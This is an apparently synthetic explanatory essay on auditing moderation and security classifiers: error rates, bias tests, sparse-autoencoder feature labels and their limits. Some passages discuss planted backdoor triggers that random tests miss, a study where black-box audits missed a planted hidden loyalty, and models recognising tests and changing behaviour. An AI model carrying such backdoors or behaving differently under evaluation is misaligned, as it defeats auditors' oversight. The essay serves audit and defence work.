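# How much weight security and moderation auditors should place on named internal features

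## What is a named internal feature, and what would an auditor use it for?

A named internal feature is a pattern of activity inside a machine-learning model that someone has labelled with a short, plain description, such as "insult aimed at a person". Researchers find these patterns by recording the numbers a model computes while it processes text, then splitting those numbers into parts that each tend to occur with one kind of content. They began with small language models, moved on to large ones, and have recently applied the method to classifiers, the models that sort posts, files or network traffic into categories such as "allow" and "remove". If the parts of a moderation model have readable names, an auditor might notice that it removes comments for a bad reason.

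### What the auditor is looking for

A news site can use a classifier to score each new comment between 0 and 1, then remove or hold back any comment that scores above a threshold. Perspective API, one such service, returns separate scores for toxicity, insult, identity attack and threat, among others (*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). It is due to close on December 31, 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). The commenting software Talk uses the toxicity score with a default threshold of 0.8, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. A commenter who exceeds the threshold gets a warning and a chance to rewrite, and if the new version still scores too high, it goes to a human moderator. Other toxicity classifiers usually have lower thresholds, and *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists several at 0.5 or 0.6.

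A false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier flags. A false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Raising the threshold gives fewer of the former and more of the latter, so the right setting depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose the score p is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 really are toxic. Removing a comment then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, where C_fp is the cost of a false positive, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_fn, where C_fn is the cost of a false negative. Removal becomes the cheaper choice once p passes

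t* = C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp),

the formula in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026). A threshold of 0.8 therefore suits a site that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed insult. Others rank the harms the opposite way. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) allows at most 5% of hateful posts to pass automatically but tolerates wrongly flagging up to 10% of harmless ones.

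"Really toxic" is less precise than the formula suggests. In Civil Comments, a standard collection of 1.8 million comments, the toxicity value is the share of human raters who called a comment toxic. If four raters in ten called it toxic, whether its removal counts as a mistake depends on the threshold the auditor chooses.

An auditor of such a system mostly looks for errors, bias and backdoors. Errors are false positives and false negatives, and finding that they cluster helps the auditor most. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the non-hateful tweets among a classifier's highest-scoring 0.5%. The largest category, profane or aggressive posts that targeted no protected group, made up 38% of the top-scoring tweets on average across languages. Many of the other non-hateful tweets quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it.

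Bias means that the mistakes fall more heavily on some people or subjects than on others. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes a case from Perspective. The model did well on its test data, and the developers had checked the raters' labels, yet users found that it wrongly flagged comments containing identity terms. A second look at the training data showed that the problem came from the labels on comments that mentioned race, religion or gender. Identity terms had become shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but are not what the model is meant to detect.

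A backdoor is a deliberate flaw, which someone with access to the training data might create by adding a few hundred insults that all contain the same odd string of characters and labeling them harmless. The trained classifier would pass any insult containing that string and behave normally otherwise. An ordinary test set would not reveal the problem, because it would not contain the string.

Security detectors have the same faults, with a malicious file or connection in place of the insult.

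In the European Union, some of this checking is a legal duty. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires independent audits of the largest platforms and search engines at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence that they have missed no misstatement. It also requires platforms to give auditors access to algorithmic systems and testing environments, and it defines tests to include measurements, experiments and checks of those systems. Online services more generally must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. An error rate doesn't explain what caused the errors, so an auditor might examine the model's internals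 to find out.

### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A text classifier splits a comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then rewrites these lists, and the last layer produces a score. A token's list at any one layer is called its activation. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) examined a news-topic classifier in which each token's activation at the chosen layer has 768 numbers.

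Each position in such a list is called a neuron, and a neuron rarely responds to only one kind of text. If neuron 212 were high only for threats, an auditor could look for threats by watching that neuron. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

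The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but this does little harm because any one piece of text contains only a few of the features. Bricken and colleagues also show that mixed neurons can lower the loss even without superposition. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common cues each predict a different next word. If the neuron is on only for cue A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because its loss is lower.

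### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features are combinations of neurons, the task is to recover the combinations. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken's group developed for language models at about the same time. An autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to reproduce its own input. The sparse kind has to build the copy from a few ingredients out of a long list. In the notation of Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, with x for the activation:

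h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature. Multiplying it by the activation x gives each feature a number for how well x matches it. Adding b_enc shifts those numbers, and ReLU turns the negative results into zero, leaving h, the list of feature strengths. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, meaning the pattern it contributes to the activation. The second line adds up these patterns in proportion to their strengths to give the reconstruction x̂. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the feature strengths, weighted by λ. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the loss over a very large number of activations (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues), without labels for which concepts to find.

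In this toy example, the activation has four numbers, x = (1.26, 1.68, 0.88, 0.66), and the SAE has six features. For simplicity, each row of W_enc equals the corresponding feature's direction, every entry of b_enc is −0.1, and b_dec is zero. The two feature names are for the reader and are not part of the SAE.

| Feature | Direction | Match with x | Strength in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("insult aimed at a person") | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 2.10 | 2.0 |
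| 2 ("quoted speech") | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | −1.26 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, 0, −1) | −0.66 | 0 |

Two features are active, so the reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, 1.6, 0.8, 0.6). Its squared error relative to x is 0.02. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, so the loss is 0.05.

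The penalty matters because six directions in a four-number space can combine in many ways to give the same activation. If feature 1 rises by 0.6 and features 3 and 5 switch on at 0.8 and 1.0, the three additions cancel exactly. The reconstruction stays the same, but four features are now active and the loss rises to 0.074. Training therefore favours the description with fewer active features, which is also the one a person has some chance of understanding.

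Ablation means switching a feature off. In the toy example, an auditor ablates feature 1 by subtracting its contribution from the activation, which leaves (0.06, 0.08, 0.88, 0.66), and then running the classifier's remaining layers. If the toxicity score drops sharply, the classifier was using that pattern, but if the score barely changes, the pattern was present and had little effect on this decision.

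Real SAEs are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues focused on one that splits 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Kerrigan and colleagues used 6,144 features for their 768-number activations and replaced the penalty with a hard limit of eight active features per token. The reconstruction always misses some activity, which therefore has no feature and no name. Bricken and colleagues also take no position on whether models are in some basic sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. An auditor who writes "the model contains an insult detector" is taking a position on that question, perhaps without realizing it.

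### How a feature gets its name

Training an SAE produces thousands of features that are numbered but not named. People can name a few dozen by hand, but not thousands. The automatic method goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Most of those descriptions scored poorly. The same approach was later applied to SAE features, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version.

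They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then showed a language model 40 short passages that activated it, with the active words marked, and asked for a description. One label described prepositions and verbs of directional movement, "often indicating a return". The choice of passages affects the wording. Using only the passages with the strongest activations tends to give a clear label that misses the weaker cases, while using passages spread evenly across all strengths can give a label too vague to use. They estimate the cost at $200 per million features, which is not much of an obstacle.

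To test the label, a language model reads it along with fresh passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. If the predictions are accurate, the label carries information about when the feature is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a recent example of a careful test. It uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, different models for explaining and evaluating, and harder negatives, which are passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. If a feature responds to insults aimed at a person, the harder negatives might be passages with rude words aimed at nobody. A label that said only "rude words" would pass a test against cooking recipes but fail against these passages.

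A label, even one that passes, describes when a feature is active, not necessarily what it does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made a language model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its input. For a classifier, the effect on the score matters most, so a label needs an ablation result beside it. Dugan and colleagues report both labels and ablation results for their detector of AI-written peer reviews. One feature, labelled as activating on the word "potential", moved the detector's raw score by about 0.5 towards "written by GPT-4o". Another, for double colons after bold section headings, appeared in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. Both features track small habits of wording and formatting, which are much narrower than the concepts people tend to imagine when they hear that a model's features have names.

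Labels of this kind are no longer the only way to describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method in which one copy of a model turns an activation directly into a description and a second copy turns the description back into an activation.

### Features, input attributions and probes

Named internal features differ from input attributions, an older tool that scores how much each word or data field contributed to a decision. LIME and SHAP are the best-known attribution methods. Suppose a classifier removes the comment "My gay neighbour thinks the mayor is wrong." An attribution would put a high score on "gay". That is useful and requires no SAE, but it doesn't explain why the word raised the score. Dugan and colleagues make the same criticism of LIME and SHAP in AI-text detection. An internal feature might show that the same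 pattern is active on "lesbian", "Muslim" and "immigrant", and an auditor could then look up every comment in the archive that activates it.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a concept chosen in advance. For example, an investigator might gather comments with and without personal insults and check whether the probe can tell them apart. If it can, the activations contain that information, but this doesn't show that the moderation model uses it. Dugan and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that classifiers built on SAE features are only as accurate as ordinary probes, so an auditor who already knows what to look for has little reason to train an SAE. The case for SAEs is that nobody has to choose the concept first, and *Position* (2025) makes this case in its subtitle, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*.

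Because of these differences, most user studies of moderators and security analysts bear only indirectly on internal features. They tested written explanations or attributions, usually shown as highlighted words. These studies can show how people react when a system offers reasons, but a highlighted word and a labelled feature can be wrong in different ways. Kerrigan and colleagues did show users internal features, in a pilot with five PhD students who already worked on interpretability or explainability. The students spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. They liked being able to rank features by the classifier's errors, but wanted to see whole articles instead of snippets, and some of them doubted the quality of the features. The pilot tested whether the tool was usable and did not include a planted fault for the students to find.

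### What a feature would have to add

Ranking features by error rate is probably their most natural use for an auditor. For each feature, Kerrigan and colleagues compute how often the classifier is wrong on the texts that activate it. The auditor then reads the list from the highest error rate down. In a moderation model, the list might show that a third of the comments that activate a "quoted speech" feature were wrongly removed. A large ablation effect for an identity-group feature would point to bias, and a feature that is active only on a meaningless string might point to a backdoor.

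A moderation system can also use features to decide what to flag. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, compared how often each feature was active in 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts, kept the few with the largest gap, and flagged any new text that activated one of them. In English, this reached an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, above 0.90. An auditor can trace every flag to a feature, a layer and a token. Features chosen on English text did noticeably worse in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The method selected features only by how often they activated, not by their names, so its success is evidence that the activation patterns are useful but little evidence that the names are accurate.

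Auditors can also test a system from the outside, which takes less work than studying its internal features. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch, by sending it comments and recording what it blocked. On some datasets, AutoMod let through up to 94% of hateful messages and blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or encourage. When they added slurs to the hateful messages that had passed, AutoMod removed every one. These inputs and outputs were enough to identify the cause, AutoMod's reliance on slurs.

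These auditors would have learned little from a feature labelled "slur" beyond what they could already show, but much more from a feature for a cue they had never thought to vary. A fair comparison would therefore take two auditors who have both run the behavioural tests and have the same number of hours, and give only one of them the feature list. The extra faults that auditor finds are the uplift from named features, and the hours lost to misleading labels count against it.

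## What can an auditor learn by testing behaviour alone?

An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs can measure how often a model is wrong and whom its mistakes affect, and can often work out which words cause them. These tests are much worse at finding rare failures, especially ones that someone has hidden on purpose. Named features are worth an auditor's time only if they reveal faults that these easier tests miss.

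### Error rates by group

The simplest test is to run the model on labelled examples it was not trained on and count the false positives and false negatives. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024, using about five million queries and four datasets. The table shows two of the datasets. Abuse in Civil Comments is mostly explicit, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains many stereotypes and insinuations.

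| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more hate in SBIC than in Civil Comments. The Civil Comments figures probably overstate how well the services perform, because the audit used only comments on which all the raters agreed.

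An auditor can also use the same outputs to check whether the threshold is causing the errors. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written statements with implicit hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful examples and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet its AUC was 0.83, meaning it would give the higher score to the hateful statement in about 83% of random hateful–harmless pairs, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful examples.

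Splitting the results by group reveals bias that an average can hide. ToxiGen had 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Error rates are harder to judge in small groups. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos and compared its errors by language. The rebuilt classifier wrongly flagged 4 of 46 harmless English clips (8.7%) and 2 of 12 harmless clips whose language the software could not identify (16.7%). With only 12 clips in the second group, the difference could easily be chance. If those were the true rates, an auditor would need roughly 300 harmless clips in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

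Subasi and Chudziak did find a significant difference earlier in the process. The system cuts each clip's text to 64 word pieces before the classifier reads it, which removes a larger share of the text from Vietnamese clips than from English ones. They needed records of what reached the classifier to see this. This doesn't prove that the cut caused any wrong decisions, but an auditor can test whether it did.

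### Sentences that differ in one term

Error rates by group can mislead if the posts about one group are simply harder to classify. To avoid this, an auditor can make a counterfactual edit, changing only the identity term and comparing the two scores. Hartmann and colleagues did this with 34 terms for marginalised groups, each matched with a term for the corresponding dominant group. They made 25,738 sentence pairs from artificial templates and 9,190 from real posts. For each pair they computed

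d = score with the dominant term − score with the marginalised term.

A negative d means the sentence scored as more hateful with the marginalised term than with the dominant one. The mean for "gay" was −0.24. A difference of that size would raise a comment's score from 0.60 with the dominant term to 0.84 with "gay", enough to cross a removal threshold of 0.8. The bias did not affect every group, since terms for Latino people usually received slightly lower scores than the term for white people.

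Google's service wrongly flagged many harmless posts about Muslims. An auditor who saw only the error rates might have blamed the identity terms, but swapping those terms in the pairs showed no large bias against Muslims. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words, such as "Islam", may have been responsible.

The method assumes that the edit doesn't change the rest of the meaning. This is reasonable for "I live with two [group]" but not for a stereotype that only makes sense about one group. A hate label was attached to 85% of the real posts that contained the chosen terms, so many of the swaps may have produced odd sentences. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that paired tests implicitly assume that the changed attribute caused any change in output. With a language model as moderator, the output may also change because of random sampling or an unimportant change in wording. The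 auditor should therefore run the same sentence several times, make some edits that ought not to matter, such as "Tuesday" to "Thursday", and check whether changing the identity terms has a larger effect.

An auditor can also compute input attributions without access to a model's internals. Hartmann and colleagues computed SHAP scores by masking words and querying the services again, which took more than a million queries. Identity terms were often among the words that contributed most to false positives. With a named feature for identity terms, the auditors might have needed fewer queries.

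### Suites of functional tests

A functional test checks one specific ability, such as telling a threat from a report of a threat. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built 29 such tests for English hate speech detectors in *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, then narrowed a list of 59 abilities to those they could test with clear answers. Eighteen tests contain hateful posts, and the other eleven contain harmless posts that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Five people checked each post, and 3,728 remained after doubtful ones were removed.

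Perspective, tested in December 2020, correctly classified 90% of the hateful posts but only 48% of the harmless ones. It got 98% right on harmless swearing, 16% on posts that quoted hate in order to condemn it, and 4% on negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die." It apparently responded to the hateful phrase and gave little weight to the words that reversed its meaning. SiftNinja, a competing product, correctly classified every neutral or positive statement about a protected group, but this meant little because it also missed 91% of the hateful posts.

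Röttger and colleagues also used the suite to compare two classifiers with the same architecture but different training data. One got 35% right on posts about women and about 70% on posts about each of the other groups. The second did worst on posts about disabled people, at 37%. This suggests that the training data played a large part in the uneven accuracy, but they acknowledge that tests of this kind give only indirect evidence about causes. Examining the model's features might help here, since the auditor already has a fault to explain.

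Passing a functional test shows only that one particular weakness did not appear in those examples, so it proves less than failing one. Most of HateCheck's examples come from templates, which limits their variety. A test with 140 posts may consist of 20 sentences, each repeated with seven different group names. HateCheck also leaves out humour, conversation history and anything not in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages but dropped reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages had no direct equivalent.

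Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way, remain difficult for newer systems. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model moderators and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with the majority judgement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than almost all the systems.

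WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post. The test was partly unfair, because WildGuard's developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, and the audit counted "harmful request" as "derogatory". The general-purpose models in the audit date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Chance and Chang also tried telling ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language did not violate the policy, and its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The instruction had made the model more lenient in general, so some of the improvement came at the risk of missing real abuse.

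### Testing on later data and new attacks

Malware and intrusion detectors also need to be tested on data newer than their training data, because attackers keep changing their methods. If an auditor shuffles several years of apps and splits them at random, the training set will contain relatives of most of the malware in the test set. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin, a well-known detector, had an F1 score of 0.85 with random splits, but 0.47 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on the next four years. A neural network using the same inputs fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

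They propose three rules for a realistic test. All the training apps must be older than all the test apps. Within each test period, harmless and malicious apps must have similar dates, or the detector may separate them by a shortcut such as which version of Android's functions each app uses. The share of malware must match the real-world share, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The last rule matters because the share of malicious apps in a test changes how many of a detector's alarms are correct, even when the detector itself is no better. If a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps, then in a test of 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, it flags 80 malicious apps and 18 harmless ones, so 82% of its alarms are correct. If 900 of the apps are malicious, it flags 720 malicious apps and 2 harmless ones, so 99.7% of its alarms are correct.

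Results are similar for more recent apps. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. Detectors that used an app's code and permissions scored about 90 out of 100 on F1 when the training and test apps came from the same period. They scored about 40 on somewhat later apps and around 30 on much later ones, with large variation in both cases.

Training a detector on earlier data and testing it on later data does not always show how well it will catch new kinds of attack. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four intrusion detectors on a standard collection of network traffic. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, all four caught more than 99.9% of attacks from families they had seen in training. Zaro then left one family at a time out of training and tested the detectors on it. Average detection fell to 76%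 for the best detector and 23% for the worst. Three of the detectors were also trained on the earlier part of each family and tested on the later part. They still caught at least 96% of the attacks, because every family appeared in both the training and test data.

*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a worse result from a different split of weekday traffic. Detectors were trained on Monday-to-Thursday traffic and tested on Friday's, which included types of attack that the training data only partly covered. The best detector missed 72% of Friday's attacks. Another caught only 8%, but its F1 score, averaged over attacks and harmless traffic, was still about 0.51 because it labelled nearly everything harmless and most traffic is harmless.

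### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an auditor tests a model on n random posts and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share p of all posts, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29 as the number of clean tests needed to bound the failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than about 0.1% of posts. On a platform with 10 million posts a day, that still allows 10,000 errors a day. Lowering the bound to 10 errors a day would take 3 million clean tests, each with a label the auditor trusts.

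The bound is much looser for uncommon kinds of post. If 1% of posts are hateful, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 hateful ones. A model that catches all 30 could still miss nearly 10% of hateful posts. An auditor who cares most about missed hate should collect more hateful posts and report the miss rate for them separately.

A clean test result is hardly any evidence that a model is free of very rare failures. A model that fails once in a million posts would pass 3,000 random tests 99.7% of the time, and a perfect model would pass them every time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any limit on the number of tests, there is a failure rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. A model's failure rate depends on what counts as a failure, so a stricter standard can sometimes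 make failures common enough to measure.

This assumes that the tests are independent and come from the posts the model actually handles. HateCheck's templates meet neither condition, so 3,000 correct answers on them would not bound the error rate at 0.1%. The result also applies only to the version the auditor tested. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly sent 3,121 texts to services from OpenAI and DeepSeek and found unannounced changes in moderation.

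### Why random tests miss a trigger

A backdoor can be far rarer than one failure in a million. Suppose that a moderation model passes any insult containing three particular tokens in a particular order, and that its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of possible sequences is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴.

Trying that many random sequences would take about four years at a million a second. Longer inputs help a little, since a random string of 50 tokens contains 48 overlapping three-token sequences, but the auditor would still need about 2.6 trillion such strings on average to find the right sequence. Real posts may be even less useful, because whoever planted the backdoor would probably choose a sequence that people don't write by accident.

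Targeted search can do far better than guessing if part of the trigger has part of the effect. Suppose the first of three trigger tokens slightly lowers the toxicity score on its own, and each further token lowers it more. The auditor can try all 50,000 tokens in the first position, keep the one that lowers the score most, and repeat this for the second and third positions, which takes 150,000 tests. But if the score moves only when all three tokens are present, the auditor can't tell from the first 50,000 tests which token to keep, and the search is no better than guessing.

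Outside information can also shorten the search. An auditor with the training data could list odd strings that occur mostly in comments labelled harmless, then add each one to an insult that the model normally flags. If there were 2,000 strings, this would take only 2,000 tests. Access to the model's internals allows other detection methods, which can be compared with this kind of search. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits using only inputs and outputs mostly missed a planted behaviour, even when the auditors knew whom it favoured.

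### Unimagined failures and recognisable tests

A test suite can also miss unintended faults if nobody thinks to test for them. For example, Hartmann and colleagues' templates contained no terms for disabled people, and their real posts contained very few, so they could not draw a firm conclusion about bias against that group.

Sampling real posts makes an audit less dependent on the auditor's imagination, and the sample can also be used to estimate roughly how much the audit has missed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies the chance that the next case will show a type of failure not yet seen. It tests its methods by drawing 3,000 sessions at a time from a collection of 4,961 whose failures are already known, so it can compare each bound on that chance with the true value. The standard Good–Turing estimate divides the number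 of failure types seen exactly once by the sample size. If 3,000 posts reveal 12 such types, the chance that the next post shows a new type is estimated at about 12/3,000, or 0.4%. This estimate applies only to posts like those in the sample, so it doesn't account for an attacker who holds a trigger back until after the audit.

General-purpose language models used as moderators may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A long run of near-identical sentences about protected groups, for example, could reveal the test because it doesn't look much like ordinary traffic. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found at least three kinds of test recognition that were only weakly related, so a model that does badly on one measure may do well on another. The study concerned safety behaviour in general, so its results may not carry over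 to moderation decisions.

If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, an auditor would learn very little from more tests of the same kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that when a model adopts a single policy under test, every result reflects that policy, so the auditor learns almost nothing about the model's behaviour elsewhere. The practical remedy is to mix test posts into live traffic, with the same instructions and format as everything else, and to write them in the style of the platform's own users.

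## How far can the name given to a feature be trusted?

A feature's label usually describes fairly well the texts that activate it most strongly. It is a less reliable guide to which texts the feature misses, and the label alone is not evidence that the feature affects the model's decision.

An auditor could take a label such as "slurs" to mean that the feature is active only on slurs, that it is active on all of them, and that the model uses it. The measure for the first claim is precision, the share of texts activating the feature that contain a slur. The measure for the second is recall, also called sensitivity, which is the share of texts containing a slur that activate the feature. The test for the third is whether the feature has a causal role, meaning that ablating it changes the decision. A feature can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

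### A feature labelled "slurs"

Suppose 60 of every 100 comments that activate the feature contain a slur, and the feature is active on 40 of every 100 comments that do. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 40%. In an archive of 100,000 comments, 1,000 of them with a slur, the numbers would be roughly these:

| | Contains a slur | No slur |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 400 | 267 |
| Feature inactive | 600 | 98,733 |

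An auditor who trusted the label would count 667 comments with slurs, a third fewer than the actual 1,000. Reading those 667 comments would reveal the feature's low precision, because only 400 of them contain slurs. It would not reveal the low recall, because the other 600 comments with slurs don't activate the feature. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of the 400 comments with slurs that activate the feature and 50% of the 600 that don't. It misses 40 + 300 = 340 of the 1,000, or 34%, but an auditor who read only the comments that activate the feature would report 10%.

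The label could also mislead an auditor who ablates the feature and finds that the toxicity score barely changes. The auditor might conclude that slurs don't affect the score, when the classifier is detecting them through other features.

An auditor would get little warning from the usual label score. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. On such a test, a language model that knew only the label "slurs" would correctly pick out 60 of the 100 active comments. It would also be right about 99 of the 100 inactive ones, since very few randomly chosen comments contain a slur, so its score would be about 80%. If the feature activated on every comment containing a slur instead of 40% of them, and its precision stayed the same, the score would still be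 about 80%. The average label in Paulo and Belrose's test scored 0.72, and only a quarter scored above 0.8.

Low precision does occur in safety filters. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained a small SAE on a one-billion-parameter language model, using 1,500 harmful prompts. Of the 473 features active enough to study, 339 responded mainly to boilerplate, such as the prompts' shared opening phrase. Each of the other 134 was strongly active on several categories of harm, so a label naming only one category would have been wrong for any of them. The strictest filter blocked any prompt that strongly activated at least one of the 134. It stopped 93% of harmful test prompts, but also 91% of harmless ones. A larger SAE trained on more varied text might well have cleaner features.

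### Testing for missed cases

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested recall more directly. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and asked a language model to write 10 similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activated it.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B language model. Of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 80% would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, but it would score 0.2 or less under 0.01% of the time, so chance can hardly explain the 23.

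To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, raters compared 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature with passages that did activate it, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, against 83% of the activating passages. The features were therefore missing texts that people considered the same as the known examples.

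Most features did well on this test, but a feature can do well even if it is narrower than its label, because the language model imitates passages that activate the feature and is not shown the label. If the "slurs" feature responded to only one racial slur, the new passages would probably contain that slur too, and the feature would score well despite missing all the others. When Tian and colleagues added automatically generated labels to the instructions, the new passages became less likely to activate the feature. They suspect that the labels were often too general.

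They also had to leave out features that were active too rarely to supply 15 passages and features that depended on a longer stretch of text. This removed 79% of the features they sampled from the million-feature SAE. The 6% figure therefore applies to common and fairly simple features, while an auditor looking for a backdoor would be more interested in the rare ones.

### Why a general feature misses specific cases

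One cause of low recall is the way SAEs are trained. A larger SAE often splits a general feature into narrower ones. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". This splitting does little harm if the auditor finds both features.

Absorption is harder to notice. The general feature still seems to cover everything, but it is inactive on cases that a narrower feature now covers. Suppose a moderation model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for insults in general and one for insults about intelligence, and its activation for a comment calling someone an idiot is the sum of the two. An SAE can represent that activation with two features at strength 1 each, for a total strength of 2. It can also give the narrower feature a direction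 that combines the two, and reproduce the same activation with that feature alone at strength √2, or about 1.41.

A sparse autoencoder can represent "idiot" with one feature that combines "insult" and "about intelligence", instead of using a separate feature for each. The reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is lower. Combining the two also introduces no error, because every insult about intelligence is an insult. Training therefore favours an "insult" feature that is inactive on "idiot". An auditor who ablated the "insult" feature on comments containing that word would see no change, because the feature was already inactive.

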